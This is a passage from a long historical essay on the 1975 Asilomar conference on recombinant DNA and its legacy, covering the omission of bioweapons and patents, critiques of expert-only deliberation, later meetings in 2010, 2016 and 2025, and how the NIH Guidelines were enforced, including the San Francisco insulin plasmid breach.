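The working group on plasmids, which included Richard Novick, a campaigner against biological weapons, tried to bring the subject back by asking the conference to call for a treaty forbidding anyone to alter microbes for military purposes. The organisers left this out of their draft. When someone asked why, Baltimore said that people disagreed over whether it was a practical matter or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry. Berg instead offered a vaguer sentence, saying that nobody should do certain experiments with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

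The Soviet government was already planning to use the new biology for weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, dates the decision to 1972 and credits it mainly to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist, and Yefim Smirnov, a general. A programme code-named FERMENT was under way before the guests reached California. An organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the weapons work inside what looked like civilian drug and biotechnology enterprises. Part of its task, according to *Nuclear blindness*, an overview of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes, was to improve the weapons through genetic engineering.

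Five Soviet scientists attended the conference. Their spokesman, Alexander Bayev, agreed with the consensus and gave Fredrickson the impression that molecular biology lagged in the Soviet Union. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025), a magazine report on the fiftieth anniversary, says the delegates were involved in the weapons programme. South Seattle Emerald agrees that they hid their connections, but counts only three of them. Zilinskas describes Bayev as a colleague of Ovchinnikov who helped set up a laboratory for microbial genetics in 1972, which places him close to the programme but doesn't show what he did for it.

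A debate at Asilomar would probably not have stopped any of this. The Soviet government had signed the convention and was breaking it. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, also describes a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s in which American officials helped persuade Moscow that the United States still had a secret programme of its own. Still, because the meeting left out weapons, 150 leading biologists spent four days on the dangers of their technique without discussing the one that Baltimore himself had called very serious.

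The guests also did not know that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had quietly applied for a patent on the method Cohen and Boyer had invented. Berg discovered this a few weeks before the conference. He was horrified, and he kept it to himself. If the guests had known, they might have suspected that the real purpose of the meeting was to end the pause so that the universities could start making money. The patent eventually brought the universities and the inventors about $255 million. One can defend leaving out weapons on the ground that the guests had no power over them, but that defence doesn't work for the patent, which was relevant to how far the guests could trust the people asking for their agreement.

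### "Asilomar-in-memory"

Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the place of science in democracies, made the best-known case against the conference in 2015, when biologists were proposing to follow its example for gene editing. Their essay *CRISPR Democracy*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, begins with the guests' definition of risk, which was that an organism might escape from a laboratory and hurt people or, to a limited extent, ecosystems. The guests therefore settled on four levels of physical containment and three of biological containment. They did not consider the effects of releasing a modified organism on purpose, as farmers now do when they sow a genetically modified crop. They also did not discuss who would own the results or be able to afford them.

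On this argument, the definition also determines who is entitled to speak. If the danger is a leak, the people who understand leaks should deal with it, and everyone else can only react to their answer. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." When outsiders raise other worries, experts tend to conclude that the outsiders have misunderstood the science. But according to Jasanoff and her co-authors, studies of such disputes repeatedly find that the objectors have different ideas about how to live with a technology.

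The excluded questions therefore come back later, when they are harder to settle. The essay's main example is the long fight over modified crops, which included boycotts, wrecked test plots and a case at the World Trade Organization. The essay treats that fight as the public reopening everything that Asilomar had closed. This is the weakest part of the argument. The conference dealt with laboratory experiments, and nothing in its statement prevented governments from holding a proper debate on crops ten or twenty years later. American officials chose not to hold one, and companies and trade rules also contributed much to the anger that followed.

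The authors answer that later officials and scientists were imitating a legend, which they call "Asilomar-in-memory", in which scientists took responsibility, kept the public safe and went back to work without interference. As evidence they cite a 2008 article in *Nature* by Berg, and object to its claim that the conference let geneticists "push research to its limits" without endangering public health. That phrase appears in the short introduction above the article, which refers to Berg in the third person, so an editor probably wrote it. This hardly weakens their case, since a legend depends on other people repeating it.

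Defenders of the 1975 conference say it could answer its question because the question was small. Cobb, who does not approve of everything the organisers did, observes that they had one limited aim, which a vote could achieve, whereas the far broader group of guests in 2025 could not agree on a single text. Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the affair, has suggested ways Berg might have opened up the process, such as taking nominations from health organisations, inviting papers from anyone and asking environmental groups for experts. He admits that this would have risked losing control of the issues.

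Each added question makes it less likely that a group will agree on everything. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has an 80% chance of agreeing on any one question, independently of the others. If its statement has to cover five questions, the chance that it agrees on all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Failing to agree would have mattered a great deal in 1975, because the pause had no fixed end and biologists were already losing patience with it.

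The calculation applies only if one group has to settle everything in one text, and France divided the work. After the Berg letter appeared, the French government's research agency set up one committee under the physician Jean Bernard to consider the ethical problems and another, of 15 experts, to work on safety. The safety committee later used the Asilomar guidelines. With this arrangement, a disagreement about ethics did not have to delay the laboratory rules. Berg's committee could have recommended something similar, and it seems fairer to criticize it for not doing so than for limiting the conference to one subject.

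### A citizens' board in Cambridge

Cambridge, Massachusetts, soon tried giving the safety question to people outside the field. Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA at P3, the second-strictest of the four levels of physical containment. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the university advertised a public meeting in the classified notices of a local newspaper in February 1976, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Few people came. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of the plan from a magazine-style cover story in the *Boston Phoenix* that June, the month the NIH issued its guidelines. Jasanoff and her co-authors are plainly right that the residents could only react.

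Vellucci enjoyed fighting Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At the hearings he asked why the work had to happen in one of the most densely populated cities in the country, and he recalled waking up as a boy to find millions of dead fish in the river that took the city's sewage. Science for the People warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre. Molecular biologists had worried about spreading cancer around the world, but few had considered what might escape through a laboratory's drains.

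The city council halted recombinant DNA work for three months and appointed the Cambridge Experimental Review Board. Its members included clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and leaders of neighbourhood organisations. Krimsky, who taught at Tufts University and sympathised with Science for the People, was also a member. They acted as a kind of citizens' court and wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt".

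In January 1977 they recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines, with further restrictions and health monitoring for laboratory workers. The council then passed a law that required strict compliance with the guidelines, banned experiments that needed P4, the highest level of containment, and set up a committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees.

These additions annoyed the scientists. Baltimore complained to the provost of MIT that the city forbade research that he wanted to do and the NIH allowed. Harvard's biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or further away until their own laboratory was ready. Still, the board, a group of mostly lay people with nothing to gain from the research and a populist mayor behind them, accepted the scientists' framework and tightened it only modestly. The board thought its independence had helped, because its members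 never had to worry about losing grants or about colleagues leaving town.

This counts against the fear that outsiders would have blocked any agreement in 1975, though the board had an easier task because the scientists had already written the rules it amended. The board also considered only the danger to the citizens of Cambridge, and said in its report that the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering were beyond its remit. So the case provides some evidence about who can settle a question of safety, but very little about whether any group could have settled the wider questions that Jasanoff and her co-authors wanted on the agenda.

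Some of the best evidence for involving outsiders came later, from biotechnology companies. In 1980 Biogen was looking for an American site, and an executive noted that Cambridge had stricter rules than other places, but that "the battle" there had already "been fought". The Genetics Institute, another new firm, first tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents turned up to question the plan, the city would not issue a permit, and by 1982 the firm had settled in Cambridge. Both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, so the rules were only part of the attraction. By 2024 some ninety communities in the Boston area had passed their own rules, and Scheffler argues that these rules helped the industry grow by making public opposition less of a risk for investors.

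### Climate engineering in 2010

The organisers of the 2010 conference on climate engineering openly copied the 1975 Asilomar conference but invited a different mix of people. Climate engineering is deliberate intervention in the climate, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere or taking carbon dioxide out of the air. *Climate engineering* (Schäfer, 2017) quotes a programme brochure that described Asilomar much as it is remembered, praising it as a landmark of scientific self-regulation and crediting its rules with preventing any dangerous release.

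The guests, however, included anthropologists, sociologists, philosophers and lawyers as well as physical scientists, and the invitation letter said the meeting would cover transparency and governance. The five principles that came out of the meeting reflect this, and none is mainly technical. Under them, research should serve the collective benefit, somebody should be responsible and liable for it, scientists should work openly and together, independent assessment should continue as the work goes on, and the public should take part. Climate scientists could not claim that liability and public consent were their own business, as the biologists of 1975 could with containment.

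In *Asilomar moments*, Schäfer and Low (2014) conclude from the contrast that a rule covering only physical effects will miss the objection to small outdoor tests, because people object partly to where such tests may lead. Some scientists argue instead that peer review and environmental assessments are enough, without special oversight, for a small test that will do no measurable harm to the environment.

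The broader discussion produced vaguer guidance. A biologist in 1975 could look up which kind of laboratory an experiment needed, but a climate scientist in 2010 who read that research should serve the collective benefit still didn't know whether she could go ahead with her test. The technology in 2010 was also at an earlier stage, and no funder was waiting to turn the text into conditions for grants, so a meeting of only physicists might have produced something just as general.

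### A closed door at Harvard, and brain tissue at Asilomar

On 10 May 2016, about 150 people met at Harvard Medical School to discuss building a complete human genome from chemicals. The organisers, who included the geneticist George Church, admitted no press and asked the guests not to post about the meeting online. Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer, turned down his invitation. That day he and Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist then at Northwestern University, published an essay arguing that nobody should plan such a project in private. They asked, for instance, whether it would be acceptable to make a copy of Einstein's genome and who would have the right to decide. They wanted a public discussion of whether to do the work at all before scientists began organising it.

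Church explained that the organisers had planned an open meeting, but had submitted a paper on the project to a journal that did not want them discussing it publicly before publication. *Science* published the proposal three weeks later, so the secrecy was brief. But his explanation also supported Endy and Zoloth's point, since the plan had gone to a journal before most of the guests had discussed it. By the time it was published, the organisers were describing the project more broadly, as an effort to cut the cost of writing and testing large genomes at least a thousandfold within ten years. That made it sound less alarming, but it also moved attention from whether anyone should write a human genome to how much it would cost. Endy later helped to organise the Asilomar anniversary meeting of February 2025, which had a much wider guest list.

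In November 2025 Asilomar hosted another meeting, on human neural organoids, which are small clumps of brain tissue that researchers grow from stem cells to study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. People worry that a sufficiently complex organoid might feel something, or that human tissue transplanted into an animal might change the animal's mind in ways that matter morally, but nobody is much afraid that an organoid will escape. Neuroscientists can measure an organoid's electrical activity, but they have no agreed test for whether that activity amounts to feeling, so the organisers can't hand the main question to the specialists as Berg did. Inviting more outsiders would not necessarily make the answer more cautious, because some, such as the parents of a child with a severe brain disorder, may want the research to go faster than the scientists do.

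## How the people in the room agree on a text

On the first morning of the 1975 Asilomar conference, David Baltimore warned the guests that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else they could turn to. Paul Berg then told them that the organisers had no experience of bringing a meeting like this to a decision. The guests had three and a half days, until noon on Thursday, to reach one.

Before the Asilomar meeting, the organisers set up three working groups and asked each to arrive with a draft report. The groups covered plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria), animal viruses, and DNA from animals and other complex organisms. The animal-virus group misunderstood the schedule. Its members discovered this when they reached Asilomar on the Sunday night, and they wrote their report after dinner.

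### Reports that did not fit together

Most of the conference looked like any other scientific meeting, with slides and technical questions. Dworkin (1978), a law professor and one of the four lawyers present, recalls in *Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* that guests who asked about policy got no answer or were told that the subject had to wait until Wednesday night.

On Tuesday morning Richard Novick presented the plasmid group's report, which was long, detailed and strict. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning geneticist, worried that its recommendations would become law. Anderson, the British specialist in gut infections, asked Novick's colleagues to raise their hands if they had ever handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience, and he then criticized their grammar. Watson called for ending the pause without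 adopting the report's restrictions. Maxine Singer immediately asked him what had changed in the six months since he had helped to start the pause.

The animal-virus group's two-page report followed that evening. On the first page, all but one member proposed that researchers restart most of the work under the National Cancer Institute's existing precautions for tumour viruses. The second page was a minority report by Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist who had tried to make colleagues sign a memorandum before he shared his hybrid viruses. He wanted nobody to join animal-virus DNA to other DNA until safer carriers existed.

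On Wednesday afternoon Donald Brown presented the third report. His group was especially worried about "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an animal's DNA and puts the pieces into bacteria without knowing what each piece does. The group put all of these experiments in its highest hazard class, which required high-containment laboratories that few biologists could get into. Under the reports as first written, random pieces of mouse DNA would apparently have needed a stricter laboratory than genes from a known tumour virus.

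Fredrickson thinks the specialists' isolation from one another made this worse, because each group suspected that strangers would restrict its work. They also had very little evidence to draw on. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, describes the difficulty as how to study the dangers without abandoning the caution that had justified the pause. For example, nobody could find out whether a bacterium carrying mouse genes was harmful without making one.

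### Brenner's case for disabled bacteria

Sydney Brenner offered a way around this. He had already advised Britain's Ashby Working Party to sort experiments by the severity of their risk, according to *Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, a paper on the regulation of gene technology. At Asilomar he began by asking whether anyone believed the work could be done with no hazard. On Tuesday afternoon he led a session on biological containment, which meant building bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive outside the laboratory.

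Until then the discussion had been about physical containment, such as hoods, filters and sealed rooms. These depend on people using them properly, whereas a disabled bacterium should die even if somebody is careless. When both are used, their chances of failure multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one experiment in 1,000 lets a single disabled bacterium escape, and that it has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. Then one experiment in a billion would leave a live bacterium outside.

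The risk is much higher in a large spill. If a million of the same bacteria escape together, and each survives or dies independently, the chance that at least one survives is 63%. A few drops of a dense culture can hold far more than a million, so the strain has to be extremely feeble, and somebody has to test this.

Brenner's idea appealed to people who wanted to get back to work, because a laboratory without air locks could still obtain a safer strain by post. That night, a group of phage specialists who worried that the plasmid group had concentrated too much on disabled plasmids designed a safer phage on paper. Within a day of presenting its first report, the animal-virus group issued another, this time without dissent, that endorsed both kinds of containment for putting animal or viral genes into bacteria.

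### The lawyers' evening

The lawyers spoke after dinner on Wednesday. Daniel Singer praised the scientists' sense of responsibility but said the public, which was paying for the research, must have a say. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them that some regulation was necessary and that it might restrict their work. By Dworkin's account, Capron was the only speaker to criticise the scientists for avoiding the policy questions they had come to discuss.

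Dworkin alarmed the scientists most. He explained that they might be personally liable if their work hurt somebody. He also went through workers' compensation and the federal law on workplace safety, and suggested in passing that the Secretary of Labor might have the final word on recombinant DNA. Any lawyer would have found this elementary, but the scientists, he writes, were as frightened of liability as a layperson might be of germs escaping from a laboratory. Some thought he opposed the research, though he was advising them to err on the side of strict self-regulation if they wanted to keep outsiders from stepping in.

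Time wrote of a "calculated shock treatment" before the final night of drafting, but Dworkin noticed less calculation by the organisers than that phrase implies. As far as he knew, the people drafting the statement never asked the lawyers for help.

### Thursday morning

The organising committee wrote for most of the night. At 8:30 on Thursday the guests received a statement of about 2,500 words in six sections. Somebody asked whether they would vote on each paragraph, and Berg said he preferred something more informal.

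Brenner then suggested testing the guests' reaction to one statement: work should proceed with appropriate safeguards, and the pause was over. An overwhelming majority raised their hands, and people relaxed. Berg next got general agreement, with reservations, that some experiments should go ahead and others should not. The trouble started when they discussed how much containment particular experiments needed. Guests tried to change the definitions of hazard from the floor, and one shouted that his working group's careful statement had "been prostituted".

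When the first lunch bell rang, Berg asked everyone who favoured the text as a provisional statement to raise a hand. Stanley Cohen protested loudly that he could not support something without seeing the wording. Berg then asked who was against it. Richard Roberts of Cold Spring Harbor counted about four hands, while Fredrickson's sources name five opponents: Cohen, Lederberg, Watson, the geneticist Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. The conference was over by 12:15.

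Accounts of the procedure differ. Dworkin remembers the guests discussing and voting on every provision separately. Fredrickson, who used the tape recordings, describes a chairman who took a poll when he thought it would help and otherwise declared that people agreed. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues write in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that guests voted by show of hands on "the various amended propositions". The guests most likely voted many times, usually on the substance of a point, with the exact wording left for later.

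### The containment scheme

In June 1975, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues set out the final version of the scheme in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They reasoned that nobody could yet measure the risks, but scientists could rank them roughly and match the precautions to the ranking. An experiment could move up or down the scale as evidence came in.

| Risk | Experiments | Laboratory | Host and carrier |
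|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection | No special requirement |
| Low | New combinations that should not make the host more harmful or harder to treat | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes sprays | Existing ones, until safer ones are available |
| Moderate | A significant potential to cause disease or upset an ecosystem | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that air flows inwards | Much less able to multiply outside the laboratory |
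| High | The harm could be severe | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested, and unable to grow outside |

A biologist who wants to copy random pieces of monkey DNA in *E. coli* must work in a moderate-risk laboratory, because warm-blooded animals can carry hidden viruses in their DNA and a virus from a primate seems particularly likely to infect people. She must also use a host and carrier that have demonstrably lost much of their ability to grow elsewhere. Once she has fully characterised a piece and knows that it contains nothing dangerous, she can move it to an ordinary host, or use a safer host in a low-risk laboratory. The same experiment with frog DNA starts in a low-risk laboratory, but still requires the safest host available.

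Berg's abandoned tumour-virus experiment was also classed as moderate risk, provided it used a disabled host bacterium. Anyone could now do it once such a bacterium existed, but in February 1975 none did. The vote ended the pause, but some experiments still had to wait for a suitable host.

Berg and colleagues still deferred copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying DNA that contained toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

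### What brought them together

The committee gave much of the credit to the unscheduled workshops on safer strains. Berg and colleagues treated the nearly unanimous vote as a sign that these had been useful. They were praising their own meeting, but the timing supports them. The animal-virus group went from a split report to a unanimous one within about a day of Brenner's session, when the lawyers had had little chance to alarm anyone. Biological containment also appealed to both sides, because it gave people like Lewis a condition that researchers had to meet, and those desperate to restart their experiments were able to meet it.

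Fear of outside regulation seems to have affected how strict the rules were. Several of the drafters told Dworkin on Thursday that the legal discussion had strongly influenced the statement. He had an obvious reason to remember that, but he also reports that guests had been stressing the need to avoid outside control since Monday. Cobb, working from the historical record, similarly concludes that most people saw a choice between reform and carrying on as before, and that they chose reform because they expected federal rules to be worse. Fear alone does not explain how they decided specific questions, such as which laboratory a piece of monkey DNA belonged in.

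Because of the deadline, some participants voted for the text even though they were unconvinced. Anderson, who disliked almost everything about the conference, voted yes. Fifteen years later he explained that he had not had time to consider all the issues, and so "couldn't be completely negative".

Berg's informal chairing helped in a different way. By the time the guests reached the parts they disliked, they had already voted to end the pause with safeguards, so anyone who then rejected the safeguards would have put the restart at risk. At the end they voted on the whole statement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of its six sections had offended a different 15% of the room. Each section would have passed by 85% to 15% on its own, yet nine guests in ten would have disliked some part of the statement. Most of them would still have voted for it if the alternative was no statement.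 A final show of hands shows how many people prefer the text to nothing, which is much weaker agreement than it appears to be.

### Was Cohen right?

Cohen, like everyone else, had held a copy of the text since 8:30, but the version Berg put to the vote included amendments that existed only in people's memories. Dworkin writes that speakers read these out so fast that it was difficult or impossible to write them down. When somebody asked for a repetition or more discussion, the usual answer was that the meeting had to finish by noon, and that the language need not be perfect because this was not a "legal" document. Lederberg complained of being "railroaded".

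The guests also agreed that the committee would redraft the statement afterwards, using the votes and any comments sent in later. Handwritten comments on a surviving draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* show how much of the wording was still open. The committee weakened its call for the "utmost caution" to "considerable caution", but elsewhere it made the rules stricter. Under the draft, the biologist with her monkey DNA could have used the safest host available. In a handwritten note, someone appears to object that this would let people start at once with existing bacteria, and in the published version she had to wait for a disabled host. That could delay a laboratory by months, and the guests had not voted on either version.

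The participants had never discussed the fifth section, a proposal for American institutions that was apparently about how to check that laboratories were following the rules. The committee left it out of the published statement and instead attached an outline of a monitoring scheme to its own report. Leaving it out was honest, but it meant that the participants had agreed on precautions without agreeing on how to tell whether people were taking them.

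Cohen was right about the wording, and it mattered more than the chair acknowledged. In Berg's defence, a provisional text could be corrected, and the committee did correct it. But the NIH's committee adopted the uncorrected text the next day.

Dworkin has a more general explanation for the near-unanimity. He compares the conference to a New England town meeting of the seventeenth or eighteenth century, where neighbours who saw each other constantly felt a strong need for peace and usually ratified whatever the town's leaders had decided. The guests at Asilomar ate together, shared rooms and seldom left the grounds, and they approved what their leaders proposed. He adds that the consensus was only apparent, because the strongest opponents had stayed away. The show of hands supports this. Watson and Lederberg thought the rules too heavy, but the signatories of the Science for the People letter,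 who wanted the pause to continue, were not there to vote.

He did admire the organisers, who had halted their own work and let the press watch, and he doubted that any of them was better off for it. But he thought the format "ultimately unsatisfactory" for making policy. The guests reacted to law with fear and to ethics with polite indifference, and by the time they met, nobody could seriously propose giving up the technique. His complaint about indifference to language seems less fair given how precise the published statement is about gloves, filters and air pressure, which were terms the scientists understood.

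### Twenty-seven texts in 2025

The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting, "The Spirit of Asilomar", had no pause to end and no single experiment to argue about. Their 300 or so guests divided into five themes:

- research on dangerous germs, and biological weapons
- artificial intelligence in biotechnology
- synthetic cells, including mirror life
- organisms intended for use outside the laboratory
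- the future of biotechnology more generally, including who should control it and benefit from it.

About a fifth of the guests were younger researchers, and people moved freely between parallel sessions. The guests soon realised that even one position paper for each theme was too much to hope for, so they outlined nearly thirty separate statements instead. The organisers called these "entreaties" so that people could support one without agreeing with every word. Twenty-seven reached the consensus threshold for being issued, which was at least 30 people willing to be named as authors or endorsers (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

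This dealt with Cohen's complaint, since people could read what they were endorsing and take their time over it. It also changed what an endorsement meant. If 30 people out of 300 support a text, it has some committed supporters, but the other 270 may oppose it, not care, or not have read it. Two contradictory texts can both pass. At the 2017 AI meeting, by contrast, the organisers kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported, so few participants can have objected to any one of them.

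The organisers defend the low threshold first by pointing to disagreement about the 1975 conference. Luis Campos, the Rice University historian who led the planning, told the guests that people remember it in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsibility, as a needless interruption of research, or as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. He and his colleagues wanted room for dissent from the start. Cobb, who took part, adds that the entreaties were meant as beginnings rather than conclusions. Jonathan Silberg, a synthetic biologist at Rice, said some people were frustrated at not getting further, but he saw the meeting as the first leg of a relay race.

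A single text on all five themes would probably have been as vague as the climate principles of 2010, and readers could not have told who disagreed with what. Some of the entreaties are quite specific. The one on AI proposes, among other things, tiers of access to biological AI models according to the risk they pose, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Rice University describes a case of the kind this proposal is meant to address. The developers of Evo 2, an AI model trained on genetic sequences, had left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but within a month of publication a user had put the data back and posted the altered model online.

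Recording a disagreement does not always clarify it. Two entreaties dealt with genetic engineering in conservation, including attempts to bring back extinct animals. They set out the arguments on each side and expressed hope that cooperation would overcome the differences. Cobb was unsure whether any compromise was possible.

### Promises and requests

In August 2026 Yonatan Chemla and Christopher Voigt published an analysis in *Trends in Biotechnology* that sorted all 27 entreaties into six groups: regulation, governance, release, data, research and community. In Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, the linguist Brigitte Nerlich notes how hard Chemla and Voigt try to reconcile positions that do not obviously agree, and applauds them for accepting the disagreement instead of forcing a consensus.

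Her own argument uses a distinction from the philosophy of language between a promise, which commits the speaker to doing something, and a request, by which the speaker tries to get somebody else to do it. Nerlich thinks the scientists of 1975 promised not to proceed without containment, and the NIH could make that commitment binding on the whole field. People who endorsed an entreaty in 2025 were making a request and had not promised to do anything themselves, so in her view a regulator has nothing to ratify. She grants that 27 voices may be more honest than one that claims a consensus, but they are also much harder to hold to account.

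The contrast is useful, though it is less clear in the wording than she suggests. Most of the 1975 statement is also advice. Berg and colleagues "urge individual scientists" to use their proposals as a guide until national rules exist, and in most of their sentences about laboratories they say what people should do. One of the few outright promises is that the participants will make safer bacteria and carriers freely available to anyone interested. The advice became something like a promise because most of the people voting for it ran the laboratories it covered.

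A government can also act on a request from people who have promised nothing, if the proposal is good and detailed enough. More than 100 researchers endorsed the idea of controlling the data used to train biological AI models, and others have since worked out a five-level scheme for data on dangerous germs. But a regulator that adopts such a scheme still has to find out whether laboratories will accept it. In 1975 the NIH already knew they would, because the laboratories' leaders had just voted for the rules.

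The 2025 guests had less reason to bind themselves. In *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, Kosmehl (2025) points out that a US government unlikely to regulate biotechnology had given scientists a chance to go further on their own. She reports that somebody suggested refusing money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, to make military use of the work less likely. People laughed politely, and one replied, "Then we wouldn't have any projects left." Kosmehl was hardly neutral, since she attended on behalf of Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns on genetically modified crops.

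## How a statement becomes a binding rule

The NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories at its first meeting, on 28 February 1975. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, Cook-Deegan's history for the US commission that considered human cloning in 1997, puts the meeting a day earlier, on the day the conference ended. Writing permanent rules took another sixteen months.

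The committee's draft of July 1975 was laxer than the text from Asilomar, and dozens of biologists wrote to complain. By December the committee had settled on a stricter version. It drew on the long report by Novick's plasmid group, which Fredrickson describes as a template for the committee's later recommendations. The participants at Asilomar had found that report too much to absorb, but the committee had months to work with it. Fredrickson, by then the NIH's director, issued the NIH Guidelines on 23 June 1976.

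### Grants as the sanction

The Guidelines were a condition of NIH grants, not a law, and nobody could go to prison for breaking them. Grace notes that some private funders imposed the same condition, and since the NIH paid for most of the research, almost every American biologist in the field had to comply.

Under the Guidelines, the head of a laboratory had to supervise the staff's safety practices and report problems in writing to the NIH and the university's biohazards committee. The university also had to file a memorandum of agreement with the NIH for the work. The local committees, now called institutional biosafety committees, did most of the checking because the NIH's office for recombinant DNA was by its own admission "desperately understaffed". So universities were inspecting their own staff, including professors who brought in a lot of money.

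The threat to grants gave universities a reason to take the rules seriously. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a university receives $100 million a year from the NIH, and that ignoring the rules on one project carries a 1% chance of losing a tenth of that money. The expected loss is $100,000, which may be more than the project brings in. A young researcher racing to make a discovery has less reason to comply, because most of the loss would fall on other people and he would get the credit.

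The Guidelines also quantified a requirement that the Asilomar participants had left vague. The middle grade of biological containment required that no more than about one bacterium in 100 million be able to preserve the foreign DNA outside the laboratory. If a million such bacteria escaped together, the chance that any of them survived would be about 1%, compared with 63% for a strain with a one-in-a-million chance of survival. Each new strain or plasmid had to be tested against this standard and certified by the NIH before use.

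### Why companies went along

The Guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money, and many people expected companies to ignore them. Grace concludes that companies followed the rules more rigorously than most universities did. Cook-Deegan also found that privately funded laboratories complied voluntarily. Neither could be certain, because companies had no duty to report breaches to the NIH.

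In *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983), Irving Johnson, who directed research at the drug company Eli Lilly, recalls that Lilly stopped its work during the pause until after the Asilomar conference. This is evidence that the pause held, since Johnson was not among those who had called for it. Lilly later began work on human insulin before there were any federal rules for large-scale production. The Guidelines set a limit of ten litres of bacteria without special permission, and producing insulin for sale would take thousands. Lilly asked the NIH committee for permission, although it was not required to.

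Grace attributes companies' compliance to social pressure, strong incentives and their ability to spend more on safety than universities could. The incentives are fairly easy to reconstruct. Lilly needed the government's approval to sell its insulin, so it had reason to avoid antagonizing health officials. If an employee fell ill and sued, a court would compare the company's precautions with accepted practice, and the Guidelines were the obvious statement of it. Congress was also considering bills that would have bound companies, and a scandal at one of them would have made those bills more likely to pass. Complying was also fairly cheap, because manufacturers want sealed tanks anyway to keep out stray microbes that can ruin a batch.

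The companies' good record is weaker evidence of a norm than it looks, because they had more reasons to comply than a university laboratory did and gave up less by complying.

### The insulin gene at San Francisco

Early in 1977 several laboratories were racing to be the first to copy a mammal's gene in bacteria, and most of them wanted the gene for insulin. The competitors included William Rutter and Howard Goodman's group at the University of California, San Francisco, and Walter Gilbert's at Harvard. The most convenient tool was pBR322, a new plasmid that two researchers in Boyer's laboratory had designed. By Cook-Deegan's account, the advisory committee had to approve a plasmid, and the NIH's director then had to certify it, before anyone could use it.

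In mid-January the committee met in Miami and approved pBR322 provisionally, pending more safety data. Boyer phoned his laboratory with the news, and a colleague passed it on to Axel Ullrich, a young German researcher who had been in the United States for six months. Ullrich apparently thought this meant he was allowed to use pBR322, and began using it. Peter Seeburg, another researcher in the laboratory, made the same mistake with the gene for rat growth hormone.

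Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the NIH had not certified the plasmid pBR322. By the end of the month he nevertheless thought he had the rat insulin gene. At a conference in Utah on 1 March, an NIH official told Goodman plainly that nobody could use pBR322 yet. Ullrich confirmed his result the next day. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March, after an argument within the group and a conversation between Rutter and the NIH's deputy director. He then copied the gene again with an inferior plasmid that the NIH certified in April. Rutter and Goodman announced the success at a press conference in May and did not mention the first attempt.

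The public learned about it on 30 September from a reporter at *Science*. According to Cook-Deegan's dates, Ullrich destroyed the material six weeks after he first heard that the plasmid was uncertified, and 18 days after the NIH official had confirmed this. Those dates don't support the researchers' claim, reported in the Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977), that they destroyed the material as soon as they realised their error. The Crimson also reported that the speed of the Californians' work had puzzled other scientists. Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science, told the newspaper that preventing a similar breach at Harvard depended entirely on the scientists regulating themselves.

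The university and the NIH investigated, the Senate held a hearing, and the NIH took no further action. It would have been hard to argue that anyone had been in danger, because tests completed that May showed that pBR322, in a weakened strain, was among the safest combinations available. The NIH certified it in July, but the rule had made Ullrich switch to a less safe plasmid.

The breach caused the university more trouble later. When the University of California accused Eli Lilly of infringing its insulin patent, Lilly argued that the researchers had knowingly used an uncertified plasmid and misrepresented where their data came from. Lilly had money at stake and looked into the breach more thoroughly than the NIH had. In December 1995 a federal judge questioned the findings of the 1977 investigations. The university largely lost its appeal in the Federal Circuit's *The Regents of the University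 of California v. Eli Lilly and Company* (1997), but mainly because its application described the rat gene and not the human gene it also claimed.

The case is stronger evidence for the norm than its lenient outcome suggests. Ullrich had not been at Asilomar and had barely arrived in the country, yet he destroyed what was probably the most valuable thing in the laboratory because a certificate was missing. But he did so late, after his superiors had spoken to the NIH, and the group kept quiet about it for six months.

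### Two more cases, and how people found out

Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had sat on the committee that wrote the Guidelines, and he openly called the dangers "imaginary". The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, discovered through a freedom-of-information request that the NIH had no memorandum of agreement on file for his experiments. The NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months while it investigated. Thomas had signed an agreement, but it had not reached the NIH, and everyone interviewed in his laboratory agreed that he had followed the safety rules. He still lost more than the laboratory that had broken the rules, which lost almost nothing.

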